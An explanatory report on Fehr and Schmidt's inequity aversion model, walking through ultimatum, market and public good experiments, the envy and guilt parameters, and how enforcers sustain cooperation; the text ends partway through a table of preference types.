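# Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion model and its extension to agents on networks that punish unjust success

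## What behaviour was the model built to explain?

Inequity aversion is a willingness to give up some of one's own earnings to make the distribution more equal. Economists use it to explain why people in bargaining and cooperation experiments often turn down the choice that would earn them the most money. The best-known formal version is in Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 paper, *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, which models a person who values money but dislikes earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, earning more.

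Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain conflicting evidence that puzzled economists. By the late 1990s, experimenters had seen people share money with strangers they would never meet, and had also seen nearly everyone in a room behave as if they cared only about their own earnings. Sometimes the same people did both within a single two-hour session.

### The games

In game theory, a game is any situation in which a person's best choice depends on what others choose. A player's material payoff is what she earns in money or points. Her utility is what the theorist assumes she maximises, and it can differ from her material payoff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a utility function can represent anything a player cares about, including feeding starving children. The self-interest model is the special case in which utility equals the player's own material payoff.

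The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game in which that assumption leads to a bad outcome. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns a reward, R. If both defect, each earns a smaller amount, P. If only one defects, the defector earns the "temptation" payoff, T, and the cooperator earns the "sucker" payoff, S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* defines the game as any with T > R > P > S. Runestone Academy's *What Makes a Prisoner’s Dilemma?* uses a common set of values, T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

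| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it earns more than cooperation whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only her own. Two selfish players end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

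The linear public good game carries the same conflict over to larger groups. Each of n players receives an endowment y and decides how much of it, g, to put into a shared project. Every unit in the project pays a return a to every member of the group, contributor or not, so that a player's material payoff is

payoff = y − g + a × (total contributions), with 1/n < a < 1.

Because a is below 1, a player loses money on each unit she contributes, but because a is above 1/n, the group gains. With four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, each player earns 32 if all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A free rider, who keeps her 20 tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, earns 44, and the three contributors earn 24 each. Contributing nothing is again the dominant strategy for anyone who cares only about her own payoff. With two players who must give all or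 nothing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

In the ultimatum game, two people divide a sum of money. The proposer offers the responder a share. If she accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. Nash equilibrium alone does not handle the order of moves well. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything under half, and the proposer offers half. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium even between two selfish players. Yet it depends on a threat that a selfish responder would not carry out, since a small sum is better than none. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game, including parts that play never reaches. It can be found by backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works towards the first. A selfish responder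 accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer offers nothing or the smallest coin available.

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other must accept the split. A selfish dictator keeps everything. Comparing this game with the ultimatum game helps to separate generosity from fear of rejection, because offers can be rejected only in the ultimatum game.

Backward induction also implies that selfish players contribute nothing in a public good game with a second stage, in which everyone sees the contributions and may then pay to reduce the payoffs of others. In Fehr and Schmidt's version of this costly punishment, the punisher pays c, with c between 0 and 1, for each unit she takes away from someone else, and she gets nothing back. A selfish player therefore never punishes. Selfish players know this, so in the first stage they behave as if punishment were impossible.

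### What people did

Proposers in ultimatum game experiments offer much more than the smallest possible amount. Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 offers from experiments in seven countries and found that 71 percent were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, while 3.8 percent were below 20 percent. Hardly anyone offered more than half. Responders often rejected low offers, giving up their own share to leave the proposer with nothing. More than half of the pooled offers (490) come from one Slovak study that counted all ten rounds. The low category for that study includes offers up to 25 percent, so the true share below 20 percent is, if anything, smaller. High stakes did not change offers much. In an Indonesian experiment over 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income for the participants, 57 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum and 5 percent were below 20 percent.

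An offer of 45 percent could come from a fair-minded proposer or from a greedy one who expects a lower offer to be rejected. The dictator game suggests that both kinds exist. In a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, another 20 percent gave half, and the rest gave something in between. A year later, Andreoni and Miller found that about 40 percent gave nothing, 40 percent gave half, and only 20 percent gave something in between. The exact shares differ too much between the two experiments to be reliable, but both results contradict the prediction that every dictator keeps everything.

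Competition produces very different behaviour. *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) reports experiments on two-person bargaining and a small market in all four cities. In the market, nine proposers each made an offer to a single responder, who could accept or refuse the highest one, and the losing proposers earned nothing. Selfish proposers should outbid one another until someone offers the entire sum. This happened in every city after five or six rounds, and the responder received almost everything. Bargaining in the same cities stayed far from the selfish equilibrium and differed from place to place. The contrast therefore cannot be explained by selfish people having played one game and fair-minded people the other.

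Competition among responders can shift the gains to the proposer. Güth, Marchand and Rullière (1997) had several responders compete for one proposer's offer. By the fifth and last round, the average offer had dropped to 15 percent, and 71 percent of responders were willing to accept nothing. Fehr and Schmidt are cautious about this result because it comes from one study with few independent groups, and offers were still falling when the experiment ended. Offers also do not always fall this low when responders compete. In experiments where the responders were workers competing for a job, and the one hired then chose how hard to work, firms kept offering substantial wages round after round, and better-paid workers put in more effort.

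Public good games show a similar split. Fehr and Schmidt collected final-round results from twelve data sets on the version without punishment, with groups of 4 to 16 people. Of the 1,042 participants, 73 percent contributed nothing, with individual data sets ranging from 54 to 89 percent. They used the final round because by then people understand the game and have no future rounds with the same partners to consider. In the opening rounds, people contributed 40 to 60 percent of their endowment on average. The prediction that selfish players contribute nothing therefore fits the final rounds fairly well but the opening rounds poorly.

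Adding a punishment stage reverses the decline in contributions. The main evidence comes from Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), which used the same groups of four, 20 tokens and return of 0.4 as the example above. The 112 participants, students of subjects other than economics, played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. In ten groups whose membership stayed the same, 82.5 percent of participants contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53 percent contributed nothing in the last round without it.

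Fehr and Schmidt's figure of "roughly 80 percent" full cooperation comes only from the fixed groups, 40 people in all. The other 72 participants were in a new, randomly drawn group every round. Punishment also raised their average contribution in the last round, from 1.9 tokens to 12.3, but they never settled on a common level, and only 14 percent of them chose the most common amount, 15 tokens. Fehr and Schmidt warn that the sample is small and that later experiments would have to show whether such high cooperation is typical.

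People mostly punished those who contributed less than the others. In the fixed groups, someone who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points and lost about two-thirds of their earnings for that round. People who contributed more than average were punished much less. Punishers could not have been trying only to improve their partners' later behaviour, because they also punished in the groups that changed every round, where they had almost no chance of meeting the same partners in the next one.

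A far larger experiment, reported in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), also found that punishment raises contributions. The researchers recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat, for 360 conditions. In the first and broader wave, punishment raised the average contribution over all rounds from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment. The 73 percent without punishment is much higher than in the older experiments, partly because it is an average over whole games, some of them with chat, rather than the last round alone. Punishment costs both sides money, so the researchers also measured group earnings, on a scale from what a group earns if nobody contributes to what it earns if everybody contributes fully.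 Depending on the type of game, punishment raised earnings on this scale by as much as 43 percent or cut them by as much as 44 percent. On average it cut them by 11 percent.

### Players on a network

In nearly all of these experiments, the groups are small and each player deals with everyone in her group. Outside the laboratory, people deal with some others but not with most. Researchers usually represent this with a network, which is a set of agents, some pairs of which are linked. Linked agents are neighbours, and an agent's degree is its number of neighbours. In a typical model, each agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with each of its neighbours and adds up its payoffs.

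Degree alone can then make some agents richer than others. For example, a central agent might have four neighbours who have no other links. If all five cooperate, the central agent earns 3 from each game, 12 in total, and each neighbour earns 3. If the central agent defects against four cooperators, it earns 20 and they earn nothing. The central agent is much richer than its neighbours in both cases, but it has taken advantage of them only in the second. An agent that looks only at earnings sees a gap of 9 in the first case and 20 in the second, but not how either gap arose.

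Fehr and Schmidt studied small groups. They kept the usual assumption that players are rational and changed the self-interest model in one way, by assuming that some but not all people dislike unequal outcomes. They asked whether this one motive could produce near-equal splits in two-person bargaining, very unequal splits in markets, free riding in groups whose members cannot punish each other, and almost full cooperation in groups whose members can.

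## What does the utility function say?

Fehr and Schmidt start with the money a player earns and subtract a penalty for each gap between her earnings and someone else's. With two players, i and j, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two material payoffs, and max(…, 0) is the number in the brackets if it is positive and zero otherwise. When j earns more, player i's utility falls by alpha (α) times the gap. Alpha measures how much she dislikes earning less than others, which Fehr and Schmidt call disadvantageous inequity. This report calls that dislike "envy" for short. When she earns more than j, her utility falls by beta (β) times the gap, where beta measures her dislike of advantageous inequity, or "guilt". Only one penalty can apply at a time, and neither applies when the two earn the same. A player whose alpha and beta are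 both zero is the selfish player of the standard model.

In a game with n players, she compares herself with each of the other n − 1:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where each sum (Σ) runs over all the other players. Dividing by n − 1 turns the sums into averages. Without that step, a person would care more about inequality, relative to money, merely because she had joined a larger group.

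In the four-person public good game described earlier, a lone free rider earned 44 tokens and the three contributors earned 24 each. A contributor with an alpha of 1 is 20 behind the free rider and level with the other two contributors, so her average shortfall is 20/3, or 6.67, and her utility is 17.33. The free rider is 20 ahead of everyone else, so with a beta of 0.25 she loses 5 and her utility is 39. In a group of ten, a single free rider 20 tokens ahead would lower the same contributor's utility by only 2.22, because her shortfall would be averaged over nine people, eight of them at her own level.

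Fehr and Schmidt call this kind of inequity aversion self-centred, because the only gaps a player cares about are those between herself and others. Suppose she earns 10 while two other players earn 20 each, so her shortfalls add up to 20. If the others earn 10 and 30 instead, the total is still 20 and her utility is the same, although the other two are now unequal. She would therefore pay nothing just to reduce the inequality between them.

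The formula also needs a reference group, the people with whom a player compares herself, and a standard for what counts as equitable. Fehr and Schmidt take the reference group to be everyone in the game and the standard to be an equal split. They argue that this suits the laboratory, where participants arrive as equals, know nothing about one another and get their roles at random. They say the right reference group outside the laboratory is an empirical question. Players do not need to see one another's earnings, as long as they know the rules well enough to work out those earnings.

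### The limits on alpha and beta

Fehr and Schmidt require beta to be at least 0, below 1, and no larger than alpha. They put no upper limit on alpha.

The model requires that beta not exceed alpha because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. The main evidence is a 1989 study in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked people to rank outcomes that differed in how much they and another person received. For a given income of their own, people strongly preferred equal outcomes to ones in which the other person earned more. Many also disliked earning more than the other person, but less strongly. Fehr and Schmidt see this as a case of loss aversion, the well-documented tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, with losses and gains measured from equality.

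Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1. At a β of 1, a richer player would be willing to burn a dollar of her own just to be less far ahead, which they find very implausible. Burning the dollar shrinks the gap between her and the poorer player by one dollar, which is worth β dollars to her. Giving it to the poorer player shrinks the gap by two dollars, which is worth 2β, so at a β of 0.5 she is indifferent between keeping the dollar and giving it away.

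Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, make the same point by rewriting the formula for the richest player in a group. Her utility becomes

U = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × average payoff of the others.

If β were 1, her own money would have no weight in her utility, and above 1 the weight would be negative. The rewritten formula also shows that someone who is ahead of everyone behaves like an altruist, since her utility rises when others gain. For the poorest player, the same rearrangement gives (1 + α) × own payoff − α × average payoff of the others, so her utility rises when others lose. Inequity aversion can therefore make the same person kind or spiteful, depending on where she stands. Pure altruism cannot produce spite, so it cannot explain why anyone rejects an offer in the ultimatum game.

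Alpha needs no upper limit because no value of it implies behavior as strange as burning one's own money to be less rich. Suppose a poorer player can pay to reduce a richer player's earnings. Spending a dollar lowers her utility by 1 + α, because she loses the dollar and falls one dollar further behind. Each dollar the other player loses is worth α to her, so she is willing to pay if her dollar takes away at least (1 + α)/α dollars. That is 1.25 dollars with an alpha of 4 and 2 dollars with an alpha of 1. The figure stays above 1 however large alpha is, so she never pays a dollar to destroy a dollar or less.

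Requiring beta to be at least zero rules out people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but leave them out because they would hardly change the results. In the ultimatum game, for example, only the responder's alpha affects whether she rejects a low offer. The exception they found is a public good game with punishment, where a free rider who enjoys being ahead might pay to reduce contributors' payoffs further. In a group of four where punishers pay 50 cents for each dollar they take away, he would need a beta of −3 or lower to do so. If they pay only 20 cents, −0.75 is enough, which is less far-fetched.

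### The ultimatum game

Let the sum be 1 and the responder's share s, so that the proposer keeps 1 − s. If the responder rejects, both earn nothing, there is no gap between them, and her utility is 0. If she accepts an offer below half, she earns s but is behind by (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s. Her utility is then

s − α × (1 − 2s).

She accepts if this is above 0. Moving the terms with s to one side gives s × (1 + 2α) > α, so she accepts any share above

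s′ = α/(1 + 2α)

and rejects any share below it.

| Responder's alpha | Smallest share she accepts (s′) | Dollars the proposer must lose for each dollar she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 1.25 |

The last column is the ratio (1 + α)/α from the previous section. A responder who rejects an offer gives up her own earnings to reduce the proposer's. If she turns down 20 percent, she gives up 20 cents of every dollar to take 80 cents from the proposer, four times as much. With an α of one third, she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting that offer.

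Even a fairly small alpha makes a responder reject some offers that a selfish person would accept. The smallest offer she accepts rises with alpha but stays below half, so nobody rejects an equal split. Nobody rejects more than half either, because a responder who is ahead could restore equality only by giving up her own larger share, which is never worth it when beta is below 1.

The proposer's best offer depends on the proposer's own beta. Up to an equal split, each dollar passed to the responder costs the proposer a dollar but narrows the gap between them by two, which brings a gain of 2β. A proposer with a beta above 0.5 therefore offers half, even if the responder would accept less. A proposer with a beta below 0.5 offers the least the responder will accept, which is s′ if the proposer knows the responder's alpha. At a beta of exactly 0.5, every offer between s′ and one half is equally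 good. No proposer offers more than half, since that would cost money and create a new inequality.

Proposers usually do not know whom they are facing. Suppose half of all responders accept any offer and the other half have an alpha of 1, and so reject offers below a third. A selfish proposer who offers next to nothing keeps almost everything half the time, or about 0.5 on average. An offer of a third is always accepted and leaves the proposer 0.67. The selfish proposer therefore makes a fairly generous offer, which looks the same as one from someone who mildly dislikes being ahead.

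These results match the ultimatum experiments, including the finding that responders reject lower offers more often. The model fits the dictator game less well. Because the recipient can't reject the offer, the model predicts that a dictator with a beta above 0.5 gives half and anyone else gives nothing, but in the experiments many dictators gave an amount in between. The model misses these gifts because its utility function is linear, so each extra dollar of a gap lowers utility by the same amount. Fehr and Schmidt point out that a penalty for being ahead that grows faster as the gap widens would produce intermediate gifts without changing the general results for the other games. They kept the linear form for simplicity.

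### Why the same people accept unequal market outcomes

In the market experiment by Roth and colleagues, nine proposers competed for one responder, who ended up with nearly all the money. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the model predicts this for any values of alpha and beta, even if every proposer is strongly inequity-averse. In the only equilibrium outcome, at least two proposers offer the entire sum and the responder accepts.

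The proof relies on a losing proposer's utility being the same whatever the winning offer is. Suppose the sum is 100 and the winning offer is 90, so that the responder gets 90 and the winner keeps 10. A loser earns nothing, and is 90 behind the responder and 10 behind the winner, 100 in all. If the winning offer were 60, the loser would be 60 and 40 behind, again 100 in all. With an alpha of 4 and nine other players to average over, a loser's utility is −44.4 in both cases.

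Winning is better than losing even for this very envious person. At an offer of 90, the winner earns 10, loses 35.6 for being 80 behind the responder, and, with a beta of 0.6, loses another 5.3 for being ahead of the eight losers. The total is −30.9. Any losing proposer would gain by offering slightly more than 90. The same holds at every offer below 100, so bidding stops only when the responder gets everything.

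In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer leaves both players with zero, which removes the inequality. A proposer in the market can't do this, because if he refuses to bid on grounds of fairness, the others still bid and the responder still ends up rich. Since no single competitor can prevent the inequality, each tries to end up on the better side of it. This is true however many fair-minded people there are, and whether or not they know about one another. It explains how the market could end the same way in all four cities of the experiment even though bargaining differed between them.

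Competition among responders works similarly but leaves more room for other outcomes. If one responder will accept an offer of zero, the others cannot stop the proposer from taking everything, and they lose nothing by accepting too. So an equilibrium with an offer of zero exists however envious the responders are, unless the proposer's beta is above (n − 1)/n in a game with n players. This threshold is 0.5 with one responder and 0.83 with five. It rises because a dollar given to one responder narrows the gap with that responder by two dollars but with each of the others by only one, so the average gap shrinks less when there are more responders.

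Responders can do better if all of them would reject a low offer. Each refusal then matters, because everyone gets zero only if all of them refuse. The highest offer they can hold out for depends on the least envious responder. If every responder has an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6, that offer is 33 percent of the sum with one responder, 29 percent with two and 22 percent with five, and it falls towards zero as more join. A single responder with an alpha of zero prevents the group from holding out, since she accepts any offer.

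Fehr and Schmidt suggest a variation of the game with competing proposers that would separate their explanation from others. After the responder picks a proposer, that proposer may withdraw the offer, in which case everyone earns nothing. Selfish proposers would never withdraw a profitable offer, and altruistic ones would not want to hurt the responder, so the option would not change the outcome with either kind. Envious proposers might well withdraw from a deal that strongly favors the responder. A responder who expects this may prefer an offer of half to a higher one, which gives proposers less reason to outbid each other. The same reasoning explains why workers competing for a job in experiments still got good wages. The worker a firm hires decides how hard to work, and so can reduce the firm's profit if the wage seems unfair. Customers in a shop usually can't reduce the seller's profit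 in this way after agreeing to buy.

Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008), in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, tested how much competition it takes to lower responders' share. They had 238 students in Zurich divide 100 units over 20 rounds, with new random partners each round. A lone responder received 42 percent on average. The responders' share fell to about 20 percent with two responders and 12 to 14 percent with five. The selfish model cannot explain this drop, since it predicts that even a lone responder gets next to nothing. The researchers also asked responders whether they expected their rivals to accept. These expectations were the main reason responders lowered their demands, as Fehr and Schmidt had proposed.

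The model did less well when two proposers competed for one responder. It predicts that the responder gets essentially everything, but she received about 75 percent. Fischbacher and colleagues found that the gap closes if the model lets players sometimes make mistakes, less often when a mistake loses them more money. A proposer who expects a rival to keep a good share by mistake need not offer everything. With this change and the mix of alphas and betas that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, the predicted average offers came close to the real ones in all four versions of the game. The claim that preferences stop mattering under competition is thus right about the direction of the effect, but two competitors are too few to produce the extreme result.

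### Intentions

The only variables in the utility function are payoffs. Capraro and colleagues class it among outcome-based preferences, which don't depend on how a result came about. The economist Matthew Rabin had already proposed an alternative in 1993, in which people are kind to those who mean well and hurt those who mean harm. Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter, but they left them out because Rabin's approach makes utility depend on beliefs about other people's motives, which is hard to work with, and because his model covers only two players who move at the same time, so it could not be applied to markets or to public good games with larger groups.

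Fehr and Schmidt also do not explain where alpha and beta come from. A person might dislike inequality itself, or she might see an unequal offer as a sign of bad intentions and want to punish it. Fehr and Schmidt argue that their formula can describe behaviour under either motive, because people usually judge intentions by results. Someone who wants to punish a greedy proposer will therefore act as if she disliked earning less than the proposer. On this reading, alpha stands in for resentment and beta for gratitude.

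The same alpha cannot describe how responders treat unequal offers from a person and from a random device. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an ultimatum experiment that Blount reported in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), in which either a person or a random device determined the offer. Some responders rejected unequal offers even from the device, so inequality matters to some extent by itself. But responders accepted significantly lower offers from the device than from a person. Each acceptance threshold corresponds to exactly one alpha, so if a responder's threshold fell from 30 to 20 percent, her alpha would have to fall from 0.75 to one third.

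Fehr and Schmidt respond that alpha and beta should stay constant across all games in which people make the offers themselves, as they do in every game in their paper. This protects their results, but it means that alpha partly measures how people respond to being treated badly, not just how much they dislike earning less than others.

Blount's experiment also had weaknesses. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, note that participants who faced human offers decided as both proposer and responder before learning their role, while those who faced the random device decided only as responders. Thinking like a proposer may have changed the first group's responses. In one version, participants were led to believe that other people had made the offers when the experimenters had made them, and some may have noticed.

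Falk and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with 112 students. Two players started with 12 points each. Player A could take up to 6 points from B, or give B up to 6, which the experimenters tripled. B could then send points back, or punish A by giving up one point for every three that A lost. In one condition A chose the move, and in the other an experimenter rolled dice in front of B to determine it, with odds copied from the choices people had made in an earlier experiment. B stated in advance how she would respond to every possible move.

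The formula predicts the same response in both conditions, since the payoffs are the same. When A chose to take 6 points, the Bs reduced A's earnings by 8.1 points on average. When a dice roll decided that A would take 6 points, the average reduction was 1.4. For a gift of 6, the Bs returned 6.6 points if A had chosen it and 1.4 if it was decided by dice. Every B responded to at least some of A's deliberate moves, but 30 percent neither rewarded nor punished any move decided by dice. The weak response to the dice rolls is only marginally significant in the main regression. A rank correlation gave a clearer result. The better the roll was for B, the better B tended to treat A, though not at every step. A referee of the paper raised the possibility that people get angry at a bad roll only when it happens to them. Stating responses in advance would then make intentions look more important than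 they are.

The experiment also casts doubt on the rule that beta cannot exceed alpha. Sending back points one for one is worthwhile only for a B whose beta is at least 0.5. If her alpha is at least as large, she should also be willing to give up one point to reduce A's total by three. Yet 21 percent of the Bs facing deliberate moves rewarded A for giving and never punished A for taking.

Another experiment, by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), is evidence against the defence that alpha stays constant as long as people make the offers. Proposers chose between a split of 8 points for themselves and 2 for the responder and one alternative, which varied. When the alternative was 5 points each, 44 percent of responders rejected the 8–2 split. When it was 10 for the proposer and nothing for the responder, 9 percent did. By the formula, anyone with an alpha above one third should reject 8–2 in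 both cases. People made the offers in both cases and the 8–2 payoffs were identical, so no fixed set of alphas can produce both rejection rates.

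## How can a few inequity-averse players make everyone cooperate?

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the same people may contribute everything or nothing to a shared project, depending on whether they can punish each other. One selfish member is often enough to stop the group from contributing when punishment isn't possible, but when it is, one very envious member can be enough to make everyone contribute, even the selfish.

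### Groups that cannot punish

In the linear public good game with a return of a, a player loses 1 − a on each token she contributes, and only guilt can make up for this loss. Two players' earnings differ by as much as their contributions do, so when a player who is ahead of everyone contributes a token, her lead over each of them shrinks by one, which is worth β to her. If a + β is below 1, she contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

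With a return of 0.4, the threshold is a beta of 0.6. At that beta, guilt lowers the utility of the lone free rider in the earlier example from the 44 tokens she earned to 32, which is what she would get by contributing too.

Players above the line contribute only if enough others do. Suppose k of the n players give nothing and the rest all contribute the same amount. A contributor who holds back one token gains 1 − a in money and is one token less far behind each free rider, but she also moves one token ahead of each of the other contributors. She keeps contributing if the guilt outweighs the two gains, which works out as

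k/(n − 1) ≤ (a + β − 1)/(α + β).

Alpha appears only in the denominator on the right, so a more envious contributor tolerates fewer free riders. One of Isaac and Walker's 1988 designs had ten players and a return of 0.75. With a beta of 0.6, contributors there would tolerate two free riders if their alpha were also 0.6, one if it were 1, and none if it were 4. An envious player can narrow the gap in this game only by stopping her contributions.

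The right-hand side reaches only a/2 even with the most favourable preferences the model allows, where alpha and beta are equal and both close to 1. So if more than a(n − 1)/2 players have an a + β below 1, nobody contributes. In the group of four with a return of 0.4, this limit is 0.6, so a single such player is enough to stop everyone from contributing. If there are few enough free riders, the others can sustain any common contribution, but contributing nothing is always an equilibrium too.

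The model thus predicts more free riding when the return is low. In the final rounds of Isaac and Walker's experiments, 83 percent of participants gave nothing when the return was 0.3, and 57 percent when it was 0.75. Selfish players would have given nothing in either case.

The model also predicts how someone responds when others contribute unequal amounts. If the other two members of a group of three contribute 2 and 6, a player with enough guilt will match the 2, because giving more would narrow her lead over one person but put her behind the other. If both contribute 4, which is the same average, she will give 4. Cheung (2013), in *New insights into conditional cooperation and punishment from a strategy method experiment*, asked 123 people in groups of three what they would contribute in each of ten such cases. Holding the average constant, they gave less the more unequal the others'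 contributions were, as predicted. But when the other two gave equal amounts, people who otherwise followed the others' lead tended to give somewhat less than the others did. This doesn't fit the linear formula, under which people either match the others or give nothing. Cheung didn't design the experiment to test the model and notes that other theories may also explain the results.

### The prisoner's dilemma

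The condition for the prisoner's dilemma follows in the same way. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and is 5 ahead, so her utility is 5 − 5β. Cooperating gives her 3. She therefore cooperates with a cooperator if her beta is at least 0.4, or in general at least (T − R)/(T − S). If both players have an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6, their utilities are:

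| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −5, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −5 | 1, 1 |

Defection is no longer dominant. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, because a player who cooperates with a defector gets a payoff of 0 and also loses utility from envy. If either player's beta is below 0.4, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

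Two fair-minded players still have to trust each other. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies what happens when players don't know each other's preferences. Most of the paper is about altruists, who value the other player's payoff at any level, but an appendix repeats the analysis with envy and guilt. A player needs only one piece of information about her opponent, the probability q that the opponent will cooperate. With the payoffs above, she cooperates if

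q × (5β − 2) ≥ (1 − q) × (1 + 5α).

If she is certain of cooperation (q = 1), she cooperates when her beta is at least 0.4, as before. If she is certain of defection, no amount of guilt is enough. When she is unsure, the more envious she is, the more confident of cooperation she must be. With a beta of 0.6, she must think cooperation at least 86 percent likely if her alpha is 1, and 95 percent likely if it is 4. No player whose alpha and beta are within Fehr and Schmidt's limits cooperates if she thinks cooperation is less than two-thirds likely.

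Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If nine in ten people have an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6, and everyone knows it, those people can all cooperate because each expects the others to cooperate, or all defect because each expects the others to defect. In Hashidate's altruism model, expectations are self-fulfilling only if a player loses more by being exploited than they gain by defecting on a cooperator (P − S above T − R), which isn't the case here. Inequity-averse players can reach either outcome without that condition, because they worry less about ending up behind when they expect more cooperation.

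One result in the appendix contradicts the condition above, because it implies that some players with too little guilt cooperate for certain. The appendix's numerical example of self-fulfilling cooperation draws beta evenly from 0 to 3, so two-thirds of the players would throw away money just to reduce their lead over others. If beta is drawn evenly from 0 to 1 instead and everything else stays the same, the only equilibrium is universal defection.

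Hashidate also considers players who don't fully trust their own estimate of how much guilt and envy others feel. Such a player leans towards the worst case, in which others feel less guilt and more envy than she estimated. With enough doubt she defects, even if her estimate was right and would have led her to cooperate. More confident people should therefore cooperate more often than less confident people with the same preferences and the same beliefs about their partner. Hashidate proposes testing this prediction but does not do so.

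Uncertainty matters less if one player moves first. A second mover with a beta above 0.4 cooperates if the first mover cooperated and defects if she defected. A selfish first mover who cooperates earns 3 if she meets such a second mover and nothing otherwise, while defecting always earns her 1. She therefore cooperates if at least a third of second movers have a beta above 0.4. Fehr and Schmidt cite two Japanese and American studies from 1996 and 1998 in which first movers cooperated much more than players who chose at the same time. Second movers often cooperated with a cooperator and almost never with a defector.

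### What punishment changes

An envious contributor can use punishment to reduce her disadvantage without cutting her own contribution. Each token she takes from a free rider costs her c tokens, so the gap between them shrinks by 1 − c. The model requires an enforcer, a player who contributes when others do and punishes those who don't.

In the same group of four, suppose three players contribute fully, one free rides, and punishment costs 0.2 tokens for each token taken away. One contributor is an enforcer with an alpha of 4 and a beta of 0.6, and the other two are selfish and never punish. The enforcer takes 25 tokens from the free rider at a cost of 5, which leaves each of them with 19.

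| | Enforcer does not punish | Enforcer punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Free rider's earnings | 44 | 19 |
| Enforcer's earnings | 24 | 19 |
| Each other contributor's earnings | 24 | 24 |
| Enforcer's utility | −2.67 | 5.67 |

Punishing puts her 5 tokens behind each of the other contributors, which she dislikes, but it closes the 20-token gap between her and the free rider. She stops after deducting 25 tokens from him because deducting more would cost her tokens and put her ahead of him. The free rider would have earned 32 by contributing like everyone else. By free riding, he earns 12 more than that if nobody punishes him and 13 less if she does, so he contributes if he knows she is in the group. Everyone then earns 32, and she never has to punish anyone.

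The same calculation with n players, of whom n′ are enforcers, gives condition (13) in Fehr and Schmidt's paper. Each enforcer is willing to punish if

c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)].

The condition comes from asking whether an enforcer would gain by taking one token less from the free rider. She would save c and fall less far behind the contributors who don't punish. But the free rider would stay further ahead of her, and she would feel guilty towards the other enforcers, who had paid their full share. The right-hand side rises with α, so envy, which undermines cooperation when players can't punish, supports it here by making the threat of punishment believable. An enforcer must also have an a + β of at least 1, or she would rather not contribute in the first place.

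Enforcers can share the cost of punishing, so each needs less envy when there are more of them. In the group of four, a lone enforcer needs an alpha above 1.5. With two enforcers whose beta is 0.6, an alpha above 0.8 is enough. With three or more, every enforcer's alpha is high enough, since the model assumes alpha is at least as large as beta.

Two players with an alpha of 1 can therefore punish a free rider together. Each takes about 11 tokens from the free rider and pays about 2, which leaves all three with 21.8. But an alpha of 1 is too low for either to punish alone, so their threat works only if each expects the other to carry it out.

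In a second game in Cheung's experiment, participants could pay one point to take three away from another player. By the formula, when both other players gave less than a contributor did, she punishes one of them if her alpha is above 2. If the third player gave more than she did, her alpha only needs to be above 1 − β/2, because paying to punish also reduces her lead over that player. Participants punished low contributors more heavily the less they gave, and more heavily when the third player had given more. Both effects go in the direction the model predicts.

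### How many groups have enforcers?

The model needs some people with a high alpha and a high beta. To see whether there are enough of them, Fehr and Schmidt estimated both from ultimatum games, using what responders rejected for alpha and what proposers offered for beta. They then assumed that the two are perfectly correlated, so that the most envious people also feel the most guilt. They call this "not fully realistic", although the evidence they cite suggests that the two do rise together. It gives four types of people:

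| Share of people | Alpha | Smallest share accepted in the ultimatum game | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0 | any | 0 |
| 30 percent | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 30 percent | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
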